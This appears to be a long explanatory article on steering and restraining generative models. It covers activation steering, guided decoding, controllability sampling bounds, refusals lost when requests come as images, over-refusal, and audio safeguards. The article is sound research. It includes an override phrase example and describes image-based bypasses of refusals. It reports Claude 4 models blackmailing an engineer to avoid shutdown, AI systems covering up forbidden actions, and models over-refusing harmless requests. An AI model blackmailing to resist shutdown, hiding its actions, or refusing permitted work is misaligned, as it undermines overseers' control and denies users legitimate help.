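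Xu and colleagues also made many of the tests deliberately difficult, using automated methods that search for inputs likely to cause failures. This finds weaknesses efficiently, because a few hundred well-chosen tests may expose a fault that thousands of ordinary requests would miss. But the share of these tests that a model fails doesn't estimate how often it will fail in normal use, and even if it passes them all, the 3 / n rule doesn't give a bound on that rate.

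A low failure rate on ordinary requests offers little protection against someone who is trying to cause a failure. If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 requests, an attacker who guesses at random has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure in 10,000 independent attempts, and most attackers will learn from their unsuccessful attempts. Developers therefore need to test random samples of real requests to estimate everyday reliability, and also search deliberately for failures to find out what a determined user could make the model do.

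## What controlling a generative model means and how it is measured

Developers and users can try to change a model's behaviour at four points: the input, the parameters, the internal vectors that the network computes while producing an answer, and the choice among possible outputs.

People also disagree about what counts as successful control. Microsoft's *Frontiers of multimodal learning*, a post about models such as the image generator DALL-E 2, defines controllability only as how much influence users have over getting the precise output they want. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, also expect a controllable model to consistently avoid undesirable behaviour.

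### Prompts and standing instructions

A prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters. Attention has different tokens to draw on, so the network computes something different. A standing instruction, or system prompt, is text that a company places before every conversation, such as "Discuss only our mortgages." Prompts take little effort to write and can express nearly anything. But a standing instruction reaches the network as tokens, just as the user's words do, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

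When a user fails to get the picture they want, either the model can't make it or the user can't find the words for it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate the two:

shortfall = (best imaginable − best the model can make) + (best the model can make − what the user got)

If a user would rate the ideal picture 10, the best picture the model can produce 9, and the picture they got 5, the model's limits account for one point of the shortfall and poor steering accounts for the other four.

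To measure the second part alone, the team showed people an image that a model had made and gave them five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model. Across ten image models, raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model that reworded the first prompt without seeing either picture achieved 52% of the improvement that people did, so much of their progress came from having several tries. Some of the difficulty comes from using words at all. On an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, the last image was closer to the target than the first 55% of the time when people rewrote prompts and 74% when they picked from variations the system suggested.

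Text is easier to describe than a picture, but a prompt for text can also change properties the user wanted left alone. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, asked language models to rewrite passages and scored each result from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Suppose a user wants difficulty to rise from 0.3 to 0.7 and formality to stay at 0.4, and the model returns a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.7. Difficulty rose by only three quarters of the requested amount. The team calls an error in the size of a requested change miscalibration. The side effect is the 0.3 rise in formality. The total movement was √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42, so the ratio of the side effect to the total movement is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

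That is close to the median of 0.72 for Llama-3.3-70B, which had the smallest side effects of the models tested. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change but had almost the same side effects. When asked for harder text, they tended to make it more formal too, and did worse when a user wanted harder but less formal text. More detailed prompts, including ones telling the model to change nothing else, did not solve the problem.

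### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so the new behaviour applies in every conversation without being requested. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a simpler version of their task, rewarding it for outputs close to the target. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but its side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. This rise was partly because the original model had returned the passage unchanged in 13% of cases, and an unchanged passage has no side effects.

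The paper also reports that fine-tuning nearly closed the gap in side effects between natural requests (harder and more formal) and unnatural ones (harder but less formal). The gap closed mainly because side effects on natural requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on unnatural requests barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317.

Amo Alonso and Pavone object that retraining takes a great deal of computation and that small later changes to the parameters can undo it. They also argue that it cannot guarantee behaviour that depends on the user, task or surroundings, because no training set covers every situation. A fine-tuned model often behaves well in situations its training never covered, but the developer has to test it to find out. Users also cannot adjust the strength of fine-tuning for a single request.

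### Changes to internal activations

Activations are the vectors inside a network while it works on a particular input. To steer them, a researcher can run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as polite and rude versions of a request, and average the difference between the resulting activations. This gives a direction v, which software then adds at one of the network's layers while the model writes:

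new activation = h + c × v

The number c sets the strength of the steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and adds little computation. Steering does not change the model's parameters, so an operator can switch it off.

A fixed push acts even when the model is already behaving as wanted. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a version that measures first. A simple formula, fitted beforehand, estimates some feature from the activation, such as how fast a robot is about to move. If the estimate lies within an allowed range, nothing happens. Otherwise the software makes the smallest change that brings it back:

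reading = w · h  
correction = (limit − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

For example, let w be (3, 4) and h be (0.2, 0.1). The reading is 1.0. If the limit is 0.5, the correction is −0.5 × (3, 4) / 25, or (−0.06, −0.08). The corrected activation is (0.14, 0.02), which gives a reading of exactly 0.5. In a simulator, this method slowed a robot controlled by π0.5 without lowering its success rate. However, the method guarantees only the reading, so the robot's actual speed will stay within the limit only as far as the fitted formula is right.

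Steering vectors can also fail or have unintended effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which a vector that worked on some inputs did nothing on others, or had the opposite effect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models, and found widespread side effects. These were often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behaviour might increase a second, while strengthening the second reduced the first. Similarity between two vectors explained at most 23% of these effects, but other methods could forecast many of them.

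A single direction also carries little information. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) found that an improved form of activation steering compared well with prompting at giving a model a persona, but that prompting remained better for complex instructions. And steering requires access to the network's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

### Guided decoding

Decoding is the step that turns the network's probabilities into output. In guided decoding, the model generates several continuations, and a separate program scores them and keeps the best. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models that describe images, which can err by naming objects that aren't in the picture or by leaving out objects that are.

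The team built a scorer for each. The first is a small vision-language model trained on pairs of descriptions, one with invented objects and one without. The second runs an object detector on the picture and calculates what share of the detected objects the description mentions. A weight w between 0 and 1 combines them:

score = w × accuracy score + (1 − w) × completeness score

The captioning model writes 30 candidates for the next sentence, the program keeps the one with the highest score, and the process repeats until the description is finished. The score is a weighted average, with weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on completeness. Suppose a cautious sentence scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for completeness, and a fuller one scores 0.6 and 0.8. With w at 0.75, the program chooses the cautious sentence, which scores 0.775 against 0.65. With w at 0.25, it chooses the fuller one, which scores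 0.75 against 0.525. A blind user who needs to trust the description can raise w, and someone cataloguing photographs can lower it to get more detail.

| Setting (LLaVA-1.5, COCO images) | Named objects that are not in the picture | Objects in the picture that the caption names |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| w = 1 (accuracy only) | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
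| w = 0 (completeness only) | 24.2% | 85.2% |

With w at 0.25, the captions contained about half as many invented objects as unguided captions and omitted no more real ones, so the user can reduce invented objects to some extent before having to accept more omissions. In one photograph, the unguided model called an otter a brown bear. With w at 1, it correctly described a black otter but omitted details of the ground, and with w at 0, it invented a boat.

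The improvement made captioning slower, with each caption taking 14.8 seconds instead of 1.4. It was also smaller for a newer model, Llama-3.2-Vision, whose rate of invented objects fell from 5.8% to 4.4%. And the method can control only properties that someone has built a scorer for. Mañas and colleagues scored objects, so a caption that correctly mentioned an otter but put it on the wrong side of a rock would not be penalized.

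### Reachable outputs, controllability and calibration

All four methods assume that the model can produce the wanted output. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, tests this assumption using control theory, the branch of engineering used to steer aircraft and regulate chemical plants. It treats a conversation as a system that starts from an opening prompt and receives a new input at each turn. After each turn, a program measures one attribute of the output, such as its formality.

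The *reachable set* of an opening prompt is the set of attribute values that some series of inputs can produce from it within a given number of turns. A model is *controllable* over a range of values if every value in the range can be reached from every opening prompt. The team required this of only 90% of opening prompts, because otherwise a single unusual prompt could make a model count as uncontrollable. *Calibration* is how closely the output matches the request. A model can reach every level of formality and still have no calibration if the level it produces is random.

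In this technical sense, "controllable" refers only to steering. A model could be perfectly controllable over a range that includes "dangerous".

### How many conversations a test needs

Researchers can't calculate a reachable set from a large network's parameters, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They divide the attribute's range into N bins and ignore any bin with a probability below p. They then ask how many samples, m, they need to hit every remaining bin at least once, with a chance of error no greater than d.

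As with a run of tests that all pass, m independent samples all miss a given bin with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. There are at most N bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to d and solving for m gives the bound. Since each sample can hit only one bin, m must also be at least N:

m ≥ max(N, log(d/N) / log(1 − p))

If formality is divided into ten bins and p and d are both 0.05, the test needs 104 samples, because log(0.005) / log(0.95) is 103.3. If a bin is still empty after those samples, the researchers can conclude that this opening prompt leads to that bin less than 5% of the time.

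Now suppose they want to test formality and sentence length together, with ten bins each. There are 100 combinations, so even if all were equally likely, each would come up only 1% of the time. The threshold p therefore has to fall, say to 0.005, which raises the bound to 1,517. Adding a third attribute with ten bins, and lowering p to match, would raise it to about 19,800. Cheng and colleagues point out that attributes tend to go together, so many combinations may never need testing. But users of a general model care about far more than three attributes.

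These figures are for a single opening prompt. Testing controllability requires repeating the process from many openings, and the chances of error add up. With the team's settings, one way to reach 95% confidence overall is to run 198 conversations from each of 64 openings, or about 12,700 conversations for one attribute.

The guarantee also depends on the inputs. If the researchers draw every request from one template, an empty bin shows only that this template rarely produces outputs in that bin. A cleverer prompt might still produce them. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees do not transfer to a different set of inputs, opening prompts or measurements.

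### Results for text and for images

In the main text experiment, three small language models received requests for a story of a given formality. After each attempt, an automatic reply gave the story's score and indicated whether it was too formal or too informal. After five turns, none of the models was controllable over the whole range when the first prompt contained no examples, but two were when it contained five.

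| Values reached, with five examples and five turns | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 100% | Not all | All | All |
| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Not all | All | Not all |

A model could be the best at one task and the worst at another. Qwen3-4B was the most reliable on formality, but when asked for a given average word length, it often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but from some openings it never produced both kinds.

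Corrections did not always help. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for 96% formality and kept writing variants of "Kindly proceed to the designated location", each scoring above 99%, despite repeated feedback that this was too formal. Larger models did better, but without examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 25 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random guessing.

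For images, the team's prompts each asked for between 0 and 20 objects of a single kind, chosen from 80 kinds, on a white background. The best model, FLUX-s, drew more objects when the prompt asked for more, but was typically off by 3.5. Placing an object in a named corner was harder, and the models tended to put it in the centre. The older DALL-E 2 also had trouble with placement. According to Microsoft, it included all the requested objects 64% of the time and arranged them correctly in 59% of those cases, so fewer than 40% of its pictures matched the prompt.

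The paper's main text calls colour saturation uncontrollable, but its appendix shows that FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, produced the full range of saturation. Users could not reliably get the level they asked for, because the correlation between the saturation requested in the prompt and the saturation of the image was below 0.1. Both models would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only the range of outputs.

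Leading models are much larger than the ones tested and may well do the same tasks easily. The results are therefore better evidence that the testing method works than of how steerable the best models are. They do show that how well a model can be steered on one attribute is a poor guide to how well it can be steered on another, which matters most for models that people use for many different tasks.

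### Why easier steering makes restraint harder

Steering succeeds if some prompt that a cooperative user would think of leads to the output they want. Restraint succeeds only if no prompt that anyone could think of leads to a forbidden output. Let R be everything that people can get a model to produce, by any input:

steering: every wanted output is in R  
restraint: no forbidden output is in R

For the hospital's mole classifier, R contains only two labels. A general instruction-following model does what the words describe, including tasks its developer never considered. A cook can photograph a handwritten recipe for four and ask for quantities for forty. The same skills, reading handwriting and scaling up a procedure, would work equally well on a handwritten recipe for a nerve agent. Learning to follow instructions puts both requests within reach, and the developer must then put the nerve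 agent request out of reach while keeping the cook's.

A model is easier to steer when it follows instructions well, but a wider range of outputs can make steering harder. A model with only one possible output would be perfectly steerable, though almost useless. Vafa and colleagues limited an image model to fewer random starting points, which reduced the number of pictures it could make. Users could then reproduce a target more closely, but the model was less able to match pictures made by other systems.

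The distinction between what a model can make and what users can get from it also matters for preventing harmful outputs. If a model can produce something harmful but nobody has found a prompt that produces it, the public is safe only by chance. Better ways of steering, such as letting users choose among suggested variations, would make the model easier to use but would also remove that protection.

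The two goals also need different evidence. One successful prompt proves that an output is reachable, but failed prompts can't prove that it isn't, however many are tried. Cheng and colleagues suggest using two bins, safe and unsafe, when finer divisions would need too many samples. With p and d at 0.05, this takes 72 samples. If all 72 are safe, the researchers can rule out an unsafe rate of 5% or more, but only for prompts like the ones they tried.

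The standards also differ. An image generator that satisfies its users two times in five is annoying but usable, because they can retry. An attacker can also retry, so a safeguard that stops most attempts may still fail against someone persistent.

Some methods suit one goal better than the other. Prompts are the most flexible way to steer, but an attacker can write them too, and whatever the user types or uploads may override the company's standing instruction. Activation steering and guided decoding are more promising for restraint because the operator runs them and the user can't reach them, but they cover only the features that someone has learned to measure. Guided decoding also needs a rule for when to stop. Mañas and colleagues' program always keeps the best of its 30 candidates, so if all 30 were harmful, it would choose the least harmful one. Fine-tuning changes the model itself,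 and developers use it to train models to refuse harmful requests.

A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following restrictions, as long as nobody gives it a conflicting instruction. A bank can simply tell a general model never to give investment advice, whereas older systems needed new code or new training for each rule. But if a customer writes "Ignore the bank's rules", the model has two conflicting instructions. The developer has to train it to follow the bank's instructions over the customer's, even when the customer claims to work for the bank or puts the request in a photograph.

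## Whether safety training on text carries over to images and sound

Much of a model's restraint comes from safety training, fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Most of the training examples are text. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, point out that harmful requests containing images are harder to collect than harmful sentences. A model that accepts images therefore usually relies on what its underlying language model learned to refuse, and gets little safety training of its own. Its developer needs to know whether it will still refuse the same request in a photograph or a recording.

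### How a refusal can get lost

Suppose a developer attaches an image encoder to a language model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Once training on captioned images has adjusted the projection layer, the model can use what it learned about chemistry when responding to images. But it will refuse a request in an image only if the image also produces the internal signal that safety training linked to refusing. Training on captions rewards accurate descriptions and does nothing to preserve that signal, so the model may answer a request in an image that it would refuse in text.

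There is also reason to expect refusals to carry over from text to images, because words and pictures share one vector space and the same layers process both. If a typed request and a pictured one produce similar vectors by the layer where the refusal signal appears, the model will refuse both without separate training on images. Spatial reasoning in text improved after training on pictures, so learning can evidently transfer between modalities.

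A pipeline that transcribes speech before passing it to a language model avoids most of the problem, because the model receives only text and can refuse it like any typed request.

### The same request with and without an image

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, measured the loss of restraint by counting how often six models refused harmful requests. They used 972 samples from eight categories of harm in an existing benchmark, which presents each request both as text alone and as text with an image.

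| Model | Refused as text | Refused with an image | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (closed) | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (closed) | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The average refusal rate of the four open models fell from 57.5% to 25.9%, so they lost more than half of their refusals. The paper gives this drop as 31.61%, but it is 31.61 percentage points. The two closed models did somewhat better, but both are cheaper models from families that OpenAI and Google have since replaced, so the gap in today's leading models could be quite different.

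A model might also fail to refuse because it did not understand the picture. To check this, Zhang and colleagues first used GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether the two versions of each request had the same meaning. For the harmful requests, the two models judged that 97% and 98% of the pairs did, respectively. The researchers then used GPT-5.4-mini to sort the answers that the open models gave instead of refusing. On average, 92% at least partly addressed the harmful request and 7% were off topic.

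This makes misunderstanding an unlikely explanation for most of the fall, but the check is weaker evidence of how much harm the answers could do. Only a quarter of LLaVA-NeXT's answers fully addressed the request, and 69% partly addressed it. The model's percentages are exact sixteenths, which do not fit the more than 900 requests it failed to refuse, so the team probably sorted only a sample.

When used as a judge, GPT-5.4-mini correctly identified nearly all the pairs as having the same meaning, yet when given the requests directly, it refused 83% of one version and 57% of the other. Comparing two requests is easier than judging one alone, but a model can evidently identify two requests as equivalent and still treat them differently.

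### A threshold that image requests do not reach

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues examined the open models' activations. At one layer, they took the average activation for typed harmful requests that the model had refused and subtracted the average for typed harmless ones. The further a request's activation lies along the resulting steering direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

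To set a threshold for refusal, they took 20 harmless requests, pushed each request's vector along the direction until the model refused, and used the median push. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful typed requests passed the text threshold, but only 43% of the image versions passed the image threshold. For Llama 3.2 Vision, the figures were 89% and 52%. In the two LLaVA models, about 32% of the typed requests and practically none of the image versions passed.

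The direction might simply have no effect once a picture is present. The team tested this by pushing the vectors of 50 harmless image requests in each model, always by the same distance:

- towards refusal, the models refused 68% to 92% of the requests
- in the opposite direction, they refused at most 8%
- at right angles to it, they refused at most 18%

The high rate for the push towards refusal is partly a result of defining the threshold as the push that makes a typical harmless request fail. The contrast with the other two directions is better evidence that the models still have a working refusal mechanism when they process images, and that harmful image requests often do not trigger it.

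Developers may therefore be able to repair refusal without teaching it again from the beginning. Zhang and colleagues trained the models to move harmful image requests past the threshold while leaving harmless ones where they were. They report an average refusal rate of 99% afterwards, with a loss of less than 2% on ordinary tasks. Their work covers only harm that could also be expressed in words.

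### A refusal direction taken from text alone

D'Incà and colleagues tried to repair the gap without any harmful images. They computed a refusal direction d in much the same way, from the average activations for accepted and refused written instructions, and scaled it to a length of one. While the model processes a picture, software adds more of whatever the activation h already contains along that direction:

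reading = h · d  
new activation = h + α × reading × d

Setting α to 1 doubles the reading, so 2 becomes 4, which makes a refusal more likely, and −2 becomes −4, which makes a refusal less likely. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this change depends on the input.

The team asked three models to caption harmful and harmless images while steering one layer at a time. At most layers, the models refused more of the harmful images than the harmless ones, even though the steering direction came entirely from text. But they also refused many harmless images. Steering one layer of Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, made it refuse 96.4% of them.

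The cause was that pictures gave high readings whatever they showed. D'Incà and colleagues corrected for this with images of random colours, which have the visual character of a picture but no content. They averaged the activations for these images and subtracted the average from the activation for each real picture. For example, suppose the random-colour images have an average reading of 2.5, a holiday photograph 2.2 and a harmful picture 3.1. Without the correction, the software steers the model towards refusal for both pictures. With it, the readings become −0.3 and 0.6, and the software steers the model only for the harmful picture because it ignores negative readings.

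The full method also uses text and the coloured images to choose the layer automatically. It sets the size of the push based on the distance to the nearer of the two text averages, so that the push doesn't move the activation far outside the range that text produces in the model.

| Model | Harmful images refused, before and after | Harmless images refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2%, 43.3% | 0.1%, 1.3% |
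| Molmo2 | 0.2%, 68.1% | 0.1%, 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2%, 70.4% | 0.5%, 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2%, 78.5% | 0.1%, 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9%, 51.1% | 0.1%, 0.6% |

Without the correction for pictures in general, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless images. The corrected method also worked on video, though unevenly. On a benchmark of harmful videos with innocent-looking questions, it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

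These results support the idea that text and images share a refusal mechanism, and they come from newer models than most of those whose internals Zhang and colleagues examined. The low starting refusal rates are weaker evidence of danger, because the models were asked to caption pictures, and a developer may want its model to describe a violent photograph for a blind user or a content moderator. The team also counted refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I am sorry", which would miss refusals worded differently.

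Steering can also have side effects that a test on harmless images does not detect. After steering, Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the harmless images, but its accuracy on university-level questions with pictures fell from 50.8% to 38.2%. The other four models' accuracy on the same questions did not fall.

Neither team tested sound. A network that takes in audio directly might produce similar vectors for a spoken request and a typed one, since both contain the same words. But an image of a written sentence also contains the same words, and Khandelwal and colleagues found that audio benefits from much less of a model's capacity than text when it makes up a small share of the training data. For now, developers have to measure how well refusals hold for speech, because they cannot infer it from the results on images.

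### Refusals of harmless requests

Steering that makes a model refuse more can be worse overall, because the model may also start to refuse harmless requests. This over-refusal can affect many more people than the harmful requests do. Suppose a service uses the steered Qwen3-VL from the table above and receives a million images a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. It would refuse 785 harmful images and about 22,000 harmless ones, or 28 harmless images for every harmful one. Before steering, it would have refused only about 1,000 harmless images but let through 858 of the harmful ones.

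*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied over-refusal in multimodal reasoning models, which write out their reasoning about a picture before they answer. The researchers compared several safety training datasets on one such model, LLaVA-CoT. They measured how often it gave harmful answers to requests designed to get past its refusals, and how often it refused harmless requests that looked sensitive.

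| Safety training | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 58.1% | 30.7% |
| MSR-Align | 11.7% | 59.6% |
| Think-in-Safety | 2.8% | 71.7% |
| VLGuard | 0.5% | 93.2% |
| The team's own method | 1.7% | 55.9% |

In one test, the model was given a picture of people playing basketball and had to judge whether the sentence "Shoot!!" was safe. After training on Think-in-Safety, it recognized in its reasoning that the picture suggested a sporting expression, but it still declined to answer because the word could also be violent. Better vision would not have helped, since the model had already interpreted the picture correctly.

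Yousaf and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is who writes the training examples. MSR-Align and Think-in-Safety contain reasoning by another, usually stronger, model, and a model that learns to imitate that reasoning also picks up the other model's threshold for refusing. The team instead had LLaVA-CoT write its own examples. For each harmful request, it drafted its reasoning, revised it with guidance about the harm, and then wrote an answer with separate guidance about the decision. Sound reasoning about a harm evidently did not ensure a refusal, since the model still answered 29.9% of harmful requests when the team guided only its reasoning, compared with 1.7% when the team guided the decision as well.

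The new method is an improvement, but it still nearly doubled the original model's over-refusal rate. The tests consist of borderline cases, so these figures don't measure how often the model would refuse ordinary users. Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, since the average score on five of them hardly changed after training on Think-in-Safety (61.1% against 61.5%).

A written safety instruction takes less work than training, but it seems to be less effective for requests inside images than for typed ones. When the team told LLaVA-CoT that the coming request was harmful and that it should refuse, harmful answers to typed requests fell from 55.6% to zero, while harmful answers to requests inside images fell only from 70.1% to 51.5%. The two results are not fully comparable, because the model does not use its multimodal reasoning mode without an image. Instructions can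 also cause over-refusal. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a safety prompt led Qwen3-VL to refuse 40.3% of the harmless requests in a test of borderline cases, more than any fine-tuned version of that model did.

### Soares and Millidge on what generalises further

The gap between text and images raises the wider question of whether an AI system's abilities carry over to situations unlike its training better than its good behaviour does.

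In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that an AI system's abilities carry over to new fields more readily than its alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its designers want. He reasoned that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, just as many different piles of apples obey the same arithmetic. A system that learns these lessons in one field can therefore use them in others. But good thinking can serve almost any goal, so nothing comparable leads the system towards the goals its designers intended.

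Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people did not come to want descendants above all else. They wanted food and sex, and once they were clever enough they invented contraception. Soares expects that an AI system will eventually become able to master fields far from its training, and that it will then stop behaving well. For instance, a system trained to accept being switched off might work out that it can't achieve its goals if it is off, and start to resist.

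Beren Millidge, in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), argued the opposite, saying that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, and small children know what they want long before they can get it. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers and can be as simple as one extra layer on top of the main network. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from ordinary text, because people constantly write about what they value. A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to deal with.

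Millidge and Soares are partly addressing different questions. Millidge asks whether a system can tell good outcomes from bad ones, while Soares asks whether it will act on the difference. Soares wrote that a model's skill at answering moral questions would not reassure him. Millidge conceded that it was not fully clear how training instils values in a system that also acts, and added that a system can find and exploit errors in a reward model if training pushes it hard enough. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute, describes the disagreement similarly. If an AI is firmly motivated to be obedient, that motivation can guide it in many new situations, but pessimists doubt that training produces such a motivation. The review traces some of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the system.

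The image results fit this distinction. GPT-5.4-mini could identify two requests as having the same meaning, as Millidge would expect, but did not refuse them consistently. But the results only weakly support Soares's view, because he predicts that a system's own goals will come to work against its safety training. The open models that Zhang and colleagues examined had no such conflict. Their refusal mechanism did not respond to some inputs, and further training largely fixed this.

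### Evidence from Claude's safety training

Anthropic met a comparable gap when its models began to use tools. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. That training had been enough for a chatbot, but it had not shown the models how to behave when sending emails or running programs.

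The team tried to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of trials across three such tests. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas lowered this only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%. Training on conversations without tools worked just as well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these conversations, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave advice.

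Good behaviour can carry over to situations unlike the training, but this depends on what the examples teach. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results on separate, broader audits. Such training is risky because it removes a useful warning sign without fixing the underlying problem. Similarly, a high refusal rate on images after training on similar images may not show that the model is safer more broadly.

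Kutasov and colleagues found that even incidental variety in training helped. When they added descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations, the model's behaviour in the tests improved faster, although it never needed the tools. By analogy, mixing harmless pictures and recordings into text-based safety training might help refusals carry over to images and sound, but the team reports no experiments with either.

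Other developers' results also suggest that the effects of alignment training can extend beyond the behaviour it targets. OpenAI found that a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, improved a model's behaviour on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of deception and harmful advice. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. This supports Soares's point that good behaviour in training doesn't settle what a system's goals are, but it also shows that developers have some influence over them.

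Anthropic's more recent *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also cites incidents in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is consistent with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods generalise but warned that their tests covered a limited set of situations. It is a reason not to assume, as an optimistic reader of Millidge might, that good behaviour will carry over by default.

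It also doesn't establish Soares's stronger claim. He was writing about systems that can master whole sciences without specific training, and most of these experiments used small or mid-sized models. Soares also said in advance that good results from weaker systems would do little to change his mind, which makes his prediction hard to test before it matters. Experiments with both tools and images give much better support to the narrower claim that a model's abilities tend to extend to new kinds of input before its restraint does. Developers can often close such a gap once they find it, but they have more places to check when a model accepts more kinds of input.

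## Safeguards when a model produces speech, images and actions

Even a model that refuses every harmful request can do harm through the form of its output. If a bank's assistant reads out a balance in an imitation of the customer's own voice, a filter that checks only the words will not detect the imitation. Developers therefore add safeguards outside the model. Most are classifiers, smaller programs that check requests before the model handles them or outputs before anyone receives them. The time available for these checks varies widely between a spoken reply, a film and a bank transfer.

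### Speech

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that in rare cases during testing, the model imitated the user's voice without being asked. In one case, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick mimicking your voice without permission*, it shouted "No!" and continued in a voice similar to the user's. A network that learns to continue audio has both voices in its input, so it can presumably continue in either. If people could trigger this deliberately, a fraudster with a short recording of someone could make the model speak in that person's voice.

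OpenAI used two safeguards to keep GPT-4o from speaking in a voice other than the chosen preset. It fine-tuned the model on replies in a few preset voices, which it had made with actors. It also built a classifier that compares the output voice with the chosen preset and ends the conversation if they differ. GPT-4o starts to answer after about a third of a second on average, which leaves no time to check a whole reply first. The classifier therefore runs while the model is speaking, so a listener may hear a fragment of the wrong voice before the conversation ends.

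In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the preset voice. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so four or five of every hundred alarms were false. The share of false alarms could be much higher in ordinary use, where deviations are rare. If half of the English test clips contained a wrong voice, the classifier must have raised a false alarm on about 4% of the others. At that rate, if the model used a wrong voice in one conversation in a thousand, there would be about 42 false alarms for every true one. OpenAI acknowledged that the system disconnected more non-English conversations than necessary.

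OpenAI reused its text safeguards for the content of speech. Software transcribes what the user and the model say, and the existing moderation classifier checks the transcripts. To measure whether refusals carried over from text, the company also converted its written safety tests into speech. The model's answers were safe in 95% of typed tests and 93% of spoken ones, and it avoided over-refusal in 81% of typed tests and 82% of spoken ones. The two-point drop in safe answers is far smaller than the loss Zhang and colleagues found for images. However, the test recordings came from a speech generator, and OpenAI warned that they might not represent real users' intonation, background noise or people talking over each other. OpenAI also scored only the words of the replies, so a harmless sentence spoken in a menacing tone would have passed.

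Some requests arise only with sound, such as asking who is speaking in a recording. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice but still to name the source of a famous quotation. It should name Abraham Lincoln when someone recites "four score and seven years ago", but should not name a celebrity who reads out a random sentence. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one, and correct answers from 70% to 83%. To avoid reproducing copyrighted songs, OpenAI built filters that block music and instructed the first test version of the voice feature not to sing at all.

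Later safeguards also cover the sound in generated videos. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* lists audio controls among the measures OpenAI described in March 2026 for its video generator, Sora 2. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI can also search by image or sound to trace a video back to Sora. Tracing helps investigators after a video has spread, but doesn't stop anyone from making it.

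### Video filters before and after generation

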